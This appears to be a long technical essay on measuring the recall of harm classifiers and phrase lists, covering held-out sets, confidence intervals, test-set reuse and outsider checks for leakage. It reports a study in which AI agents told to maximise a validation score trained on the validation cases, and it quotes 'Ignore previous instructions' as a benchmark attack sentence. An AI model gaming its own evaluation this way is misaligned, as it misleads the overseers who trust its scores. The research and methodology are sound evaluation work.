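3. Seal the test side. Someone other than the rule writer should keep it and publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Shire and Kim published checksums for every part of *PIDS-Bench*. A checksum shows that the cases haven't changed, but not that nobody has read them. Sealing also comes too late if the rule writer already knows the whole battery, since no part of it can then serve as a held-out set.
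4. Tune the rules on the tuning side as often as necessary. If this side needs its own validation set, divide it by group as well.
5. Freeze the rules together with the matching code, and record a dated checksum of both.
6. Score the test side once, and report recall and the false-positive rate separately for unread families, unread datasets and outside writers. If recall is high on the unread families but low on the unread datasets, the rules depend on wording specific to the datasets that the author read.

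## How many new cases are needed, and what do they prove?

Even a properly separated test set has a limited number of cases, so luck affects the score. A rule list that catches half of all new scam-letter requests will catch exactly five out of ten held-out requests only about a quarter of the time, and seven or more about one time in six. Readers of a held-out score therefore need to know how far it could be from the true rate.

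### The range around a score

A confidence interval is a range of recall values reasonably compatible with a result. If the *n* harmful cases are independent and the classifier flags each with probability *R*, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval excludes a value of *R* if, at that value, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of getting the observed number of flags or fewer, or less than a 2.5% chance of getting that number or more. Over many tests, intervals made this way contain the true recall at least 95% of the time.

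With no flags on 50 cases, the calculation is short. The chance of that result is (1 − *R*)<sup>50</sup>, which falls to 2.5% when *R* is about 7%, so the interval runs from 0% to 7%. Other results give:

| Flagged harmful cases | Exact 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |
| 2 of 14 | 2% to 43% |
| 4 of 14 | 8% to 58% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |

The 0 of 50 comes from Maiorano's first rule set on AdvBench, and the two results out of 14 come from Kwon's word list before and after the additions from outside text.

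If a test of *n* cases has no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If the true miss rate is *u*, the chance of no misses is (1 − *u*)<sup>n</sup>. This equals 5% when *u* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no misses in 50 cases, the miss rate could therefore be as high as about 6%. The table's limit is 7% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which changes the 3 to about 3.7.

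A small test set can show that recall has collapsed, but it is too small to confirm high recall. Kwon's list had caught 92% of the visible cases. If its recall on the new cases had really been 90%, the chance of catching two or fewer of 14 would have been less than one in ten billion. Even if it had caught all 14, the confidence interval would have extended down to 77%.

Many reports use a simpler formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) for a score of *r*. It works badly on small sets. For 2 of 14, it gives a range from −4% to 33%. For 50 of 50, the standard error is zero, so the formula implies that recall is exactly 100%, though a classifier with a true recall of 97% would get that score about 22% of the time.

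Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula on simulated results, where they knew the true rate. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for *k* flags is

[*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

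For 2 of 14, the Wilson interval runs from 4% to 40%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice, but the difference between the two intervals is small here and doesn't affect any conclusion about Kwon's list.

### Planning the number of harmful cases

The same calculation gives the smallest test that can support a claim of high recall. The table lists that size for each claim at 95% confidence, this time using a one-sided limit because only the lower end matters.

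| Claim | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can fail such a test. A classifier with a true recall of 97% has only a 17% chance of catching all 59 cases needed to support a claim of 95% recall. An author should therefore plan a larger test that allows some misses, and has to fix its size before scoring. Someone who misses one case out of 59 and then extends the test to 93 gets a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

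Maiorano's second rule set flagged 15 of 50 AdvBench prompts (30%) and 7 of 50 HarmBench prompts (14%) in the log system. If recall were the same on both collections, a gap at least this large would still occur about 9% of the time. Chance is therefore a possible explanation for the drop, along with tuning and a change of target. An 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 30% to 14% takes roughly 100 cases in each set, by the standard approximation used in the sample-size calculator of the software library *evalci* (2026).

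It is better to compare two rule lists on the same cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each case, because the same cases tend to be hard for different systems and the shared difficulty then cancels out. Of 14 cases in Kwon's test, the additions caught two that the earlier list had missed. The exact interval for the gain in recall on similar text is 2 to 43 percentage points.

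### Why paraphrases count for less

All these figures assume independent cases. Paraphrases of one request aren't independent, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated requests.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula for the loss, which it credits to the survey statistician Kish. With an average of *b* cases per family and a correlation of ρ between results in the same family, the variance of the score grows by the factor

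1 + ρ(*b* − 1).

Dividing the number of cases by this factor gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For ten requests in five versions each:

- if ρ is 0, the 50 cases count as 50;
- if ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3 and they count as about 17;
- if ρ is 1, the factor is 5 and they count as 10.

Miller measured the effect on results from Anthropic's models. The 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for these families made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, and the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a third set, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. The loss varies too much between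 test sets for an author to assume a standard value.

For a rule list, ρ depends on how much wording the paraphrases share. It could be close to 1 if every version keeps the phrase that the rule looks for, and much lower if each version has new wording. An author can estimate ρ from a test with both hits and misses, but not from a perfect score, because then every case has the same result. The usual correction also fails on a perfect score because it again gives a standard error of zero. Counting each family of paraphrases as one case is more cautious. If 50 of 50 comes from ten requests, it becomes 10 of 10, and the lower limit for recall drops from 93% to 69%.

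The test set also needs many families. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for the usual correction, which tends to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer. Fifty different requests are therefore more useful than ten requests in five versions each, although both give 50 cases to score.

### Benign cases and rare harm

A held-out test needs both harmful and benign cases, because a classifier that flags every text has perfect recall and one that flags none has no false positives. The benign cases also have to be new, since whoever wrote the rules may have narrowed them to avoid false alarms on the old ones.

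Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly, cannot replace separate rates. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue for precision and recall, because accuracy misleads when harm is rare. In their example from Facebook, 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech. A program that flagged none of the 1,000 would be 99.8% accurate but have a recall of zero.

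Precision, which depends on the mix of cases, falls as harm gets rarer. Let *h* be the share of texts that are harmful, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *hR* / (*hR* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

With a recall of 75%, precision changes as follows:

| Share of texts that are harmful | Precision if *f* is 5% | Precision if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 63% | 99% |
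| 1% | 13% | 88% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 60% |

A test set that is half harmful hides how much the difference between the two false-positive rates matters when only 0.2% of messages are harmful. For at least half of the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the false-positive rate must be at most about 0.15%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 2,000 benign cases with no false positives. With only 50 such cases, the rate could still be as high as 6%, or 6,000 false positives in 100,000 benign messages.

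The choice of benign cases matters as much as their number. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three trained prompt-injection detectors on 339 benign prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Such prompts, like Maiorano's benign prompts, tend to overstate false alarms in ordinary use. To predict how many false alarms analysts will have to read, an author needs a random sample of real benign traffic.

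### Estimating recall on real traffic

A battery can resemble real traffic only approximately, so an operator may prefer to measure recall on the traffic itself, but nobody has read the messages that the classifier passed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the standard method for document searches, which is to sample both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents. The same method works for a classifier. If the rules flag 500 of a million messages, the operator samples from both the 500 flagged messages and the 999,500 that passed.

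1. Reviewers read all 500 flagged messages and find that 450 are harmful.
2. They read a random sample of 3,000 from the 999,500 unflagged messages and find 3 harmful ones.
3. A rate of 3 in 3,000 implies about 1,000 harmful messages among all the unflagged ones.
4. Estimated recall is 450 / (450 + 1,000), or about 31%.

The recall estimate is uncertain because it relies on only three harmful messages found among the unflagged ones. The exact interval for 3 in 3,000 runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 200 to 2,900 missed messages, so recall could be anywhere from 13% to 69%. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged messages and found 30 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 31%, but the interval would narrow to between 24% and 40%.

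A smaller sample is more likely to make the classifier look perfect. If one unflagged message in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 contains no harmful message 74% of the time, and the estimate of recall is then 100%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have a reason to keep samples small if they report only the estimate. The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, with samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, true recall is 25% but the estimates average 31%. Reporting the interval removes the advantage of a small sample, because the interval widens as the sample shrinks.

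Reviewer errors matter more here than on a battery. If reviewers wrongly call one benign message in 1,000 harmful, a sample of 3,000 will produce about three false finds, as many as the total in the example. A second reviewer should check every harmful message found in the unflagged sample. Mixing flagged and unflagged messages before the review also helps, because reviewers then can't tell what the classifier decided.

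**Sampling where misses are likely.** Wei and colleagues reduce the amount of reading needed by using a trained classifier to divide the texts into groups and sampling the groups at different rates. Suppose the classifier picks out the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged messages, and 90 of 1,000 sampled from that group are harmful. This group alone contains about 900 misses, with a lower bound of 730 from the exact interval. The upper limit on recall is therefore about 38%, compared with 69% from the simple sample.

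The lower limit for recall hardly changes. Even if reviewers use the other 2,000 readings on the remaining 989,500 messages and find nothing harmful, those messages could still include about 1,800 misses. Targeted sampling can efficiently show that recall is low, but showing that recall is high still requires a large random sample of the messages that look harmless.

### Blair and Maron's test of legal searches

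Blair and Maron (1985) made the best-known measurement of this kind in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They studied STAIRS, an IBM program that searched for documents containing chosen words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer who made the request stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

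Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The lawyers had believed they were finding more than 75% of the relevant documents.

The searches missed relevant documents because people describe the same thing in different words, which is also why a list of harmful phrases misses harmful text. One set of searches looked for "accident" together with relevant names, but other documents called the accident an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and often included none of the names. People who might have been to blame tended to choose the milder words. For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

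The lawyers had no easy way to notice the gap, because they saw only what the searches returned, and most of it was relevant. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) uses the phrase "fallacy of abundance" for the mistake of assuming that few relevant documents remain because some were easy to find. The million-message example above also combines high precision (90%) with low recall (31%).

To find missed documents, the researchers looked at near matches to the searches that had satisfied the lawyers. If a search required four terms, they sampled documents that contained some of the four but not all. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. Someone testing a verb-plus-object rule could likewise sample messages that contain the verb or the object but not both.

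The researchers sampled only places where they expected misses, so they could have overlooked relevant documents elsewhere. True recall was therefore probably lower than the 20% estimate, which is also subject to sampling error. Blair points out that a weak search for misses always makes recall look higher, so recall figures from different evaluators may not be comparable.

The study's 20% recall doesn't carry over to harm classifiers. The searchers often required several terms at once to keep each set of results short enough for a lawyer to read, which lowers recall. A classifier that blocks messages automatically doesn't have that limit. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on text search, objected that the study's recall was typical of systems in use and even rather good. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers' own estimate of recall was almost four times too high.

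## How does a held-out set stop being held out?

A held-out set gives one unbiased score. If the author changes the rules because of that score and tests the new rules on the same cases, the second score is partly in-sample, because the new rules depend on those cases. This is usually called adaptive reuse. For example, Maiorano's 50 AdvBench prompts were held out for the first rule set but not for the second.

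The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set can never be a true test set again once the developer has information about it. That is correct in principle, but how much a later score is inflated depends on what the developer learned.

### What the author learns from one look

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound the chance of a misleading score by counting the answers that the rule author could have received about the test set. Suppose that any rule list fixed in advance has at most a β chance of a misleading score, such as one that is ten points too high. If the author first receives one of *a* possible answers and then chooses a list, the chance is at most *a* × β, because each answer leads to one list and the chances for those lists add up to at most that total.

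An answer with *a* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(*a*) bits of information. A count out of *n* has *n* + 1 possible values, so a bare recall score gives away at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + 1) bits. For 50 harmful cases, the limits are:

| What the author learns in one look | Possible answers | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether recall beat the previous best | 2 | 1 |
| The number of cases flagged | 51 | 5.7 |
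| The number flagged in each of five categories of ten | 161,051 | 17.3 |
| Which numbered cases the rules missed | about 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 |
| The text of one missed case (15 words from a vocabulary of 1,000) | 10<sup>45</sup> | 150 |

The last figure is an overestimate, since most strings of 15 words make no sense. But to catch a missed case, the author only needs to add a phrase from its text to the phrase list. After reading all the misses once, the author can add enough phrases to reach 100%. An author who sees only a score of 30 out of 50 learns that 20 cases still need rules, but not what any of them contains.

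Scores can still reveal the wording of sealed cases if nobody limits how often a classifier is scored on them. Suppose a program starts with an empty list and tries 1,000 narrow phrases one at a time. Each phrase matches 0.1% of harmful texts, independently of the others, and the program keeps a phrase only if it raises recall on 50 sealed cases. The program will keep about 31 phrases and reach a recall of about 63% on the sealed cases, although nobody has read them. On new harmful texts, those 31 phrases have a recall of about 3%. All 1,000 phrases together would catch about 63% of new harmful texts too, so the inflation comes from keeping only the phrases that happened to match the sealed cases.

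Separate scores for each category reveal more about the test set than a single total. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case the number of test cases needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the attacker saw results by task, one attack in ten produced a gap of at least 8.4 points between the reused and held-out scores, averaged over the four benchmarks. With overall scores only, the figure was 4.1 points. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

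### Luck among many versions

An author also inflates the score by keeping the best of several versions. Suppose an author writes 100 rule lists, each with a true recall of 30%, and tests them on the same 50 cases, and that the lists hit and miss independently. A single list catches 15 cases on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 3.2. The best of the 100 will typically catch about 23, or 46%. Its true recall is still 30%, so it should score about that on fresh cases.

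The best of only ten lists would score about 40%, and the best of 100 lists with 500 cases would score about 35%. Real versions are usually edits of one list and catch mostly the same cases, so their scores differ less by chance.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard limit on this kind of luck. If the author fixes *k* lists before seeing any result on the *n* cases, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

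2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)).

The possible error therefore grows slowly, with the square root of ln(*k*)/*n*. With 50 cases, it is 19 points for one list, 29 for 100 lists and 36 for 10,000. These are upper limits, so they exceed the 16 points of luck in the example.

The limit no longer holds when the author chooses each list in the light of earlier scores. There is then no fixed set of *k* lists, because each score can send the author in any of 51 directions, and the author follows the one that suits these particular cases. Blum and Hardt show how much worse this can be with an attack on a hidden set of harmful and benign labels:

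1. Submit *k* random guesses at all the labels.
2. Keep the guesses that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each case, take the majority vote of the guesses kept.

Each of these guesses is right slightly more than half the time by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), but the vote is no better than a coin toss on new cases. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √*k* by 10 but √ln(*k*) by only 1.4.

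### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork et al., and Blum and Hardt, each propose letting the author access the held-out set only through a program that limits what the author can learn from the set.

The reusable holdout uses an algorithm called Thresholdout. The author can read the tuning set freely, but only the program has access to the held-out set:

1. The author submits a rule list, and the program scores it on both sets.
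2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the program returns the tuning score. The author learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with a small random error and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also varies the threshold at random, which makes it hard to work out the exact held-out score by submitting many similar lists.

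Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with 10,000 random features and random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. They selected 500 features that correlated with the labels in both the training set and an ordinary held-out set of 10,000 cases. A classifier built from these features was over 63% accurate on both sets. A phrase-mining program would make the same mistake if it kept the phrases that worked on both halves of a battery and then reported its score on the second half. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy.

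Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which people submit many classifiers and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. Applied to recall, it works like this:

1. Score the new list on the hidden cases.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, such as ten points, publish the new score in rounded form.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

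Under the Ladder, the author can't tell whether a rejected list was slightly better than the best one or much worse. With a ten-point step, the published score can rise only about ten times, however many lists the author submits, so there are fairly few possible score histories. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. In their simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote attack strongly biased ordinary scores but had little effect on the Ladder's. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to one competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

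Both methods work better with large test sets than with a typical harm battery. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires about 1.4 million held-out cases for Thresholdout to answer 100 questions with a budget of one and errors of at most ten points at 95% confidence. They don't intend the formula's constants for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 cases and looser settings. A heavily patched list would also use up the budget quickly, because its tuning score of 100% would differ from the held-out score every time.

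Neither method helps once the author has read the hidden cases. An author who has read 20 missed requests can copy a phrase from each into the rules, and the Ladder will publish the higher score because recall on those cases has risen. Adding random errors of a few points to the score can't hide a rise from 60% to 100%.

### Why reuse has often done little harm

Researchers had used some test sets for years without such protection, and two studies from 2019 checked how much harm this had done. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had tested thousands of classifiers. They followed the original collection procedures and ran existing classifiers on the new images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy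 fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, and attributes the drops largely to differences between the old and new images.

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, which supports that explanation. If researchers had fitted newer classifiers to the old test images, those classifiers should have lost their lead on the new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier round of the CIFAR-10 work, found that the best classifiers' lead even grew.

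The other study, also led by Roelofs, covered more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website that ranks entrants on one part of the test data during a competition and on another part at the end. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that the fresh test data had the same distribution as the reused data, so a shift in distribution can't have skewed the comparison.

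Milder forms of tuning give similar results. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) examined automatic searches for good training settings. In about 60% of them, they found no sign that luck in the validation scores had caused the search to pass over a better setting.

Test-set size explains part of this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* puts the usual size of a machine learning test set at 10,000 cases or more. At 10,000, the limit for 100 fixed versions is about 2 points instead of 29. Blum and Hardt also note that researchers who respond only to clear improvements in effect apply the Ladder.

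Neither reason applies to an author who patches a classifier's rules against a battery of 50 cases. Kaggle also withholds the labels, even when entrants can see the test cases. Withholding labels gives some protection in a competition to predict the quality of photographs, but almost none for a harm battery, because anyone who reads a request for a scam letter can label it.

### When the author reads the misses

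*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) comes closest to comparing access to scores alone with full access to the cases. In it, agents based on Claude Opus built models for eight tasks, including sentiment classification and image recognition. The agents could submit models for scoring on a validation set but couldn't see its cases. After up to several hundred rounds, validation and held-out results were still close on all eight tasks. Agents told only whether each model beat the best so far did just as well.

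Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation cases themselves and told them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The agents often trained their models on the validation cases, which is much like copying phrases from missed prompts into a classifier's rules. This was a deliberate stress test, and for several tasks the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to reward memorisation. The result therefore doesn't show how often access alone leads to overfitting.

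Bertran and colleagues argue that reusing a held-out set is usually harmless because good strategies are short. To test this, they gave new agents the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens. In the runs with scores only, the new agents came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Gains from memorised validation cases disappeared even with a 128-token description. A short description of a list with 65 phrases copied from 65 missed cases would likewise leave out the wording that produced the score.

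The good results with scores alone also depended on large validation sets, most with 5,000 to 50,000 cases. For agents that learn only whether a model improved, Bertran and colleagues calculate a maximum error of 4.7 points after 50 submissions and seven improvements on 5,000 cases. With 50 cases, the same formula gives a maximum of 47 points.

The most direct evidence for hand-written lists is still Kwon's experiment, in which recall fell from 92% on the cases used for tuning to 14% on new ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar fall in recall for rules that detect attacks on computer systems, from 85% on the attacks used for tuning to 22% on attacks not seen during tuning. Recall fell about as far for other tuned detectors, in one case from 97% to 30%, so the new attacks may also have been harder to detect.

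A cleaner experiment would give two authors the same starting phrase list, show one only the scores and the other the missed cases, and compare their revised lists on fresh text. Until someone does this, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the ImageNet and Kaggle results don't justify trusting a phrase list whose author has read the missed cases.

### Keeping a test set usable

Reading the cases a rule list misses is often the best way to improve it, so whoever writes the list should expect to use up test sets and plan for that. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. For a harm classifier, whoever keeps the test cases should also run the frozen rules on them and return only the result. If a coding agent writes the rules, the cases should be on a machine it can't access.

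The custodian should log every look at the held-out set and count looks by all colleagues and agents together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows why the count should be combined. In its analysis of the Ladder, a leaderboard mechanism, the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls.

The custodian of the held-out set can reduce leakage further by answering only "pass" or "fail". *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes yes-or-no answers for scientific hypotheses. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that improve themselves, and divides the permitted error rate among all possible histories of answers.

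In a simple case, the author claims a recall of at least 90% and may make up to five attempts, stopping at the first pass. Only one sequence of results, an unbroken run of failures, leads to another attempt, so allowing a 1% risk of a false pass on each attempt keeps the total risk at or below 5%. If a pass requires no misses, the test needs 44 harmful cases, only 15 more than the 29 needed for a single attempt at the 5% level. This calculation holds only if the author learns only whether each attempt passed, so it no longer holds if the custodian mentions that most of the misses were about parcels.

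Once a rule writer has read the misses, the whole set has to be retired as a test set. Removing only the missed cases would leave the ones that the rules already catch, so recall on the remainder would be 100%. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to a validation set after each round, but a set whose misses have been read is better treated as a development set. The old cases remain useful as a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before.

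To keep a fresh set for the final recall figure, an author with 400 unrelated harmful cases could divide them into four sealed sets of 100. The author reads the misses from three of them, one set at a time, while developing the rules, and the custodian keeps the fourth until the rules are final. The final figure is less precise as a result. If recall is 50%, the 95% interval is about 40% to 60% with 100 cases, compared with 45% to 55% with all 400.

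*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a way to divide the data that uses fewer sealed sets: training data, a validation set for detailed diagnosis, a second validation set that shows only a summary score, and a final test set. The second validation set can show whether the rules have begun to fit the cases the author has already read, without using up the final set. If the author changes even one rule after the final test, the score applies only to the earlier version, and the new version needs a test on new cases.

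## How can an outsider check a reported recall score?

Most people who rely on a recall score took no part in the test that produced it. They see a figure such as 100%, and perhaps the rule list, and have to work out whether the test cases influenced the rules. Six checks can help, listed here roughly from least to most effort. A suspicious result on any one of them doesn't prove leakage, because it can have other causes, but it is a reason to go on to the next check.

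| Check | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Ask who wrote what, and when | The developers' answers, or the change history |
| Count the cases that each rule catches | The rules and the battery |
| Measure the wording that rules and battery share | The rules and the battery |
| Remove each family and the rules it prompted | The rules, the battery and a record of the families |
| Reword the battery | The battery, a way to run the classifier, and two helpers |
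| Run outside text | A way to run the classifier, and new harmful and benign text |

Customers of a commercial service seldom see its rules or its battery, so they can usually only question the vendor and run outside text.

### Who wrote what, and when

An outsider should ask who wrote the test set, who wrote the rules, and which came first. The score is most credible if the developers finished the rules before someone else wrote the test set. It is suspect if the rule writer also wrote the test set, or read it before finishing the rules.

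Many developers keep their files in a version-control system, which stores every change with its date and a short note. A typical sign of leakage is a run with 20% recall, followed by a change that adds a batch of phrases and a run with 100% recall on the same cases. A note such as "fix failing cases" confirms that the rules were tuned on those cases. If a coding agent wrote the rules, its log will usually show whether it opened the file of test cases.

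The order of changes can be unavailable or misleading. Developers who publish everything in one upload don't show the order in which they made changes. Even when the order is visible, rules added just after a test run may have come from customer complaints that arrived that week rather than from the test results. The developers can support that explanation by producing the complaints.

An outsider can also read the comments in the code. The comments for d027, prompt-shield's style detector, say it has low recall on attacks written in the style of the surrounding text. Munirathinam acknowledges that the original F1 of 1.000 didn't show this.

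### How many cases each rule catches

Suppose a developer reports 100% recall for a list of 20 rules on 30 harmful requests. The requests come from ten seed prompts about different scams, in three versions each, and every request matches exactly one rule. Counting the matches gives:

| Requests that the rule catches | Rules | Requests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 ("scam", "gift card", "parcel is held", "won a lottery") | 12 |
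| 2 | 2 ("advance fee", "fake invoice") | 4 |
| 1 | 14 (such as "grandson stranded") | 14 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

Fourteen of the 20 rules catch only one request each. If the developer copied those rules from the requests they catch, their catches are almost no evidence of how the classifier would perform on new text. Rules that catch more than one request account for at most 16 of the 30 catches (53%).

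It is also suspicious that every rule matches at least one request in the test set. Someone who writes 20 rules without seeing the test set will probably include a few that match nothing in it. If each rule had an independent 50% chance of matching something, all 20 would do so about once in a million times. Even if each had a 90% chance, all 20 would match only 12% of the time.

Both patterns can arise innocently. A list of drug names copied from a reference book may catch one case per name because the battery mentions each drug once. The developer may have deleted unused rules to keep the list short, which doesn't raise recall on the battery.

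### How much wording they share

The next check is to find, for each rule, the longest run of words that it shares with any case in the battery. If the rule is a regular expression, the outsider first has to write out the strings it matches. A phrase rule shares its whole wording with every case it catches, so a shared phrase is suspicious only if two people would be unlikely to come up with it separately. An example is "flat that does not exist", which few people would think of, unlike "identity theft".

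Searching other text can make this judgement less subjective. If a phrase occurs in the battery and the rules but in none of a million other messages on similar subjects, the developer probably copied it from the battery. A misspelling that appears in both is even stronger evidence. The innocent explanation is that the battery's author and the rule writer both quoted the same source, such as a widely forwarded scam letter.

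Several papers from 2026 report checks for overlap between a trained detector's training text and its test text, but each check can miss the kind of copying that inflates a phrase list's score. Corll compared hashes of whole texts, which finds only exact copies.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, describe Tri-Guard, their model that reviews an AI agent's plans and decides whether the agent should proceed, revise the plan or refuse. To check for leakage, they measured how much of the test material from two benchmarks also occurred in the training data, using sequences of 1 to 13 words. The overlap was 0% for sequences of 10 and 13 words, so they reported no evidence of verbatim leakage. They attribute the overlap in shorter sequences mostly to common English words and generic task terms.

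That is a reasonable test for long copied passages, but it has at least three blind spots:

- Most phrase rules are far shorter than ten words. "Won a lottery" has three, so a check that sets short overlaps aside would never find it.
- GPT-5.4 rewrote many of the training tasks. A rewritten copy of a test task could share its content without sharing ten words in a row. The training tasks came from other benchmarks, so there is no particular sign that this happened.
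- The comparison covered tasks and descriptions of tools, but not the sentences that carry the attacks, such as "Ignore previous instructions". The training data included attack sentences from another benchmark, and the two sets could resemble each other.

Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, compared training and test prompts by meaning as well as wording. They trained language models to choose between answering, waiting, asking for clarification and refusing, and tested refusals on 144 held-out HarmBench prompts. They excluded any training prompt that shared its first 60 characters with a held-out one. Then they converted every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the most similar training prompt for each held-out prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 2 of the 144 held-out prompts scored above 0.90 and 113 scored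 below 0.65.

In both of the closest pairs, the prompts were requests for a passage from a novel and differed only in the novel's title. Preeti and colleagues conclude that near copies alone are unlikely to explain the model's perfect recall on these prompts, but they say it may have learned patterns common to the whole benchmark.

The 60-character comparison misses a copied prompt with a new opening. Embeddings can catch that, but they compare whole prompts, so two requests on different subjects can get a low similarity score even when they share a distinctive phrase. A rule that copies the phrase from one request would still match the other. For a rule list, searching for the rules' phrases is therefore better than comparing whole prompts.

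### What is left without each family

A rule that catches three requests may be broad, or it may just match three versions of one prompt, and counting matches can't show which. To find out, the outsider takes each family of versions in turn, deletes the rules written in response to it, and scores the remaining rules on that family. If the history doesn't show which family led to a rule, a workable substitute is to delete every rule whose matches all lie in the family being tested.

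In the example, "parcel is held" catches all three versions of one request and nothing else, and "won a lottery" does the same for another. The other four rules with several matches each work across families. The results are:

| Families | Still caught in each family | Still caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (parcel and lottery) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| 6 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 18 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
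| Total: 10 | | 10 of 30 |

Recall falls from 100% to 33%, well below the 53% that seemed possible from the count of matches. With only ten families, the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

The 33% figure may still be too high, because the developer might not have found every broad rule without the family under test. Suppose the change history shows that "scam" and "gift card" were on the list from the start, but the developer added "advance fee" and "fake invoice", each after reading one missed request. A stricter check also deletes each of these two rules when testing the family that prompted it. The classifier then catches two fewer requests, 8 of 30, or 27%.

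A large fall suggests that the rules depend on wording from particular families. But the substitute for a missing history can wrongly discount a good rule. If the developer took "parcel is held" from a police warning, for example, the rule's matches on all three requests should count. A family may also be the only one about its kind of harm, so removing it leaves no rule on the subject. Recall then falls because the battery covers the subject thinly, though the developer still has no evidence that the list would catch that kind of harm in new words.

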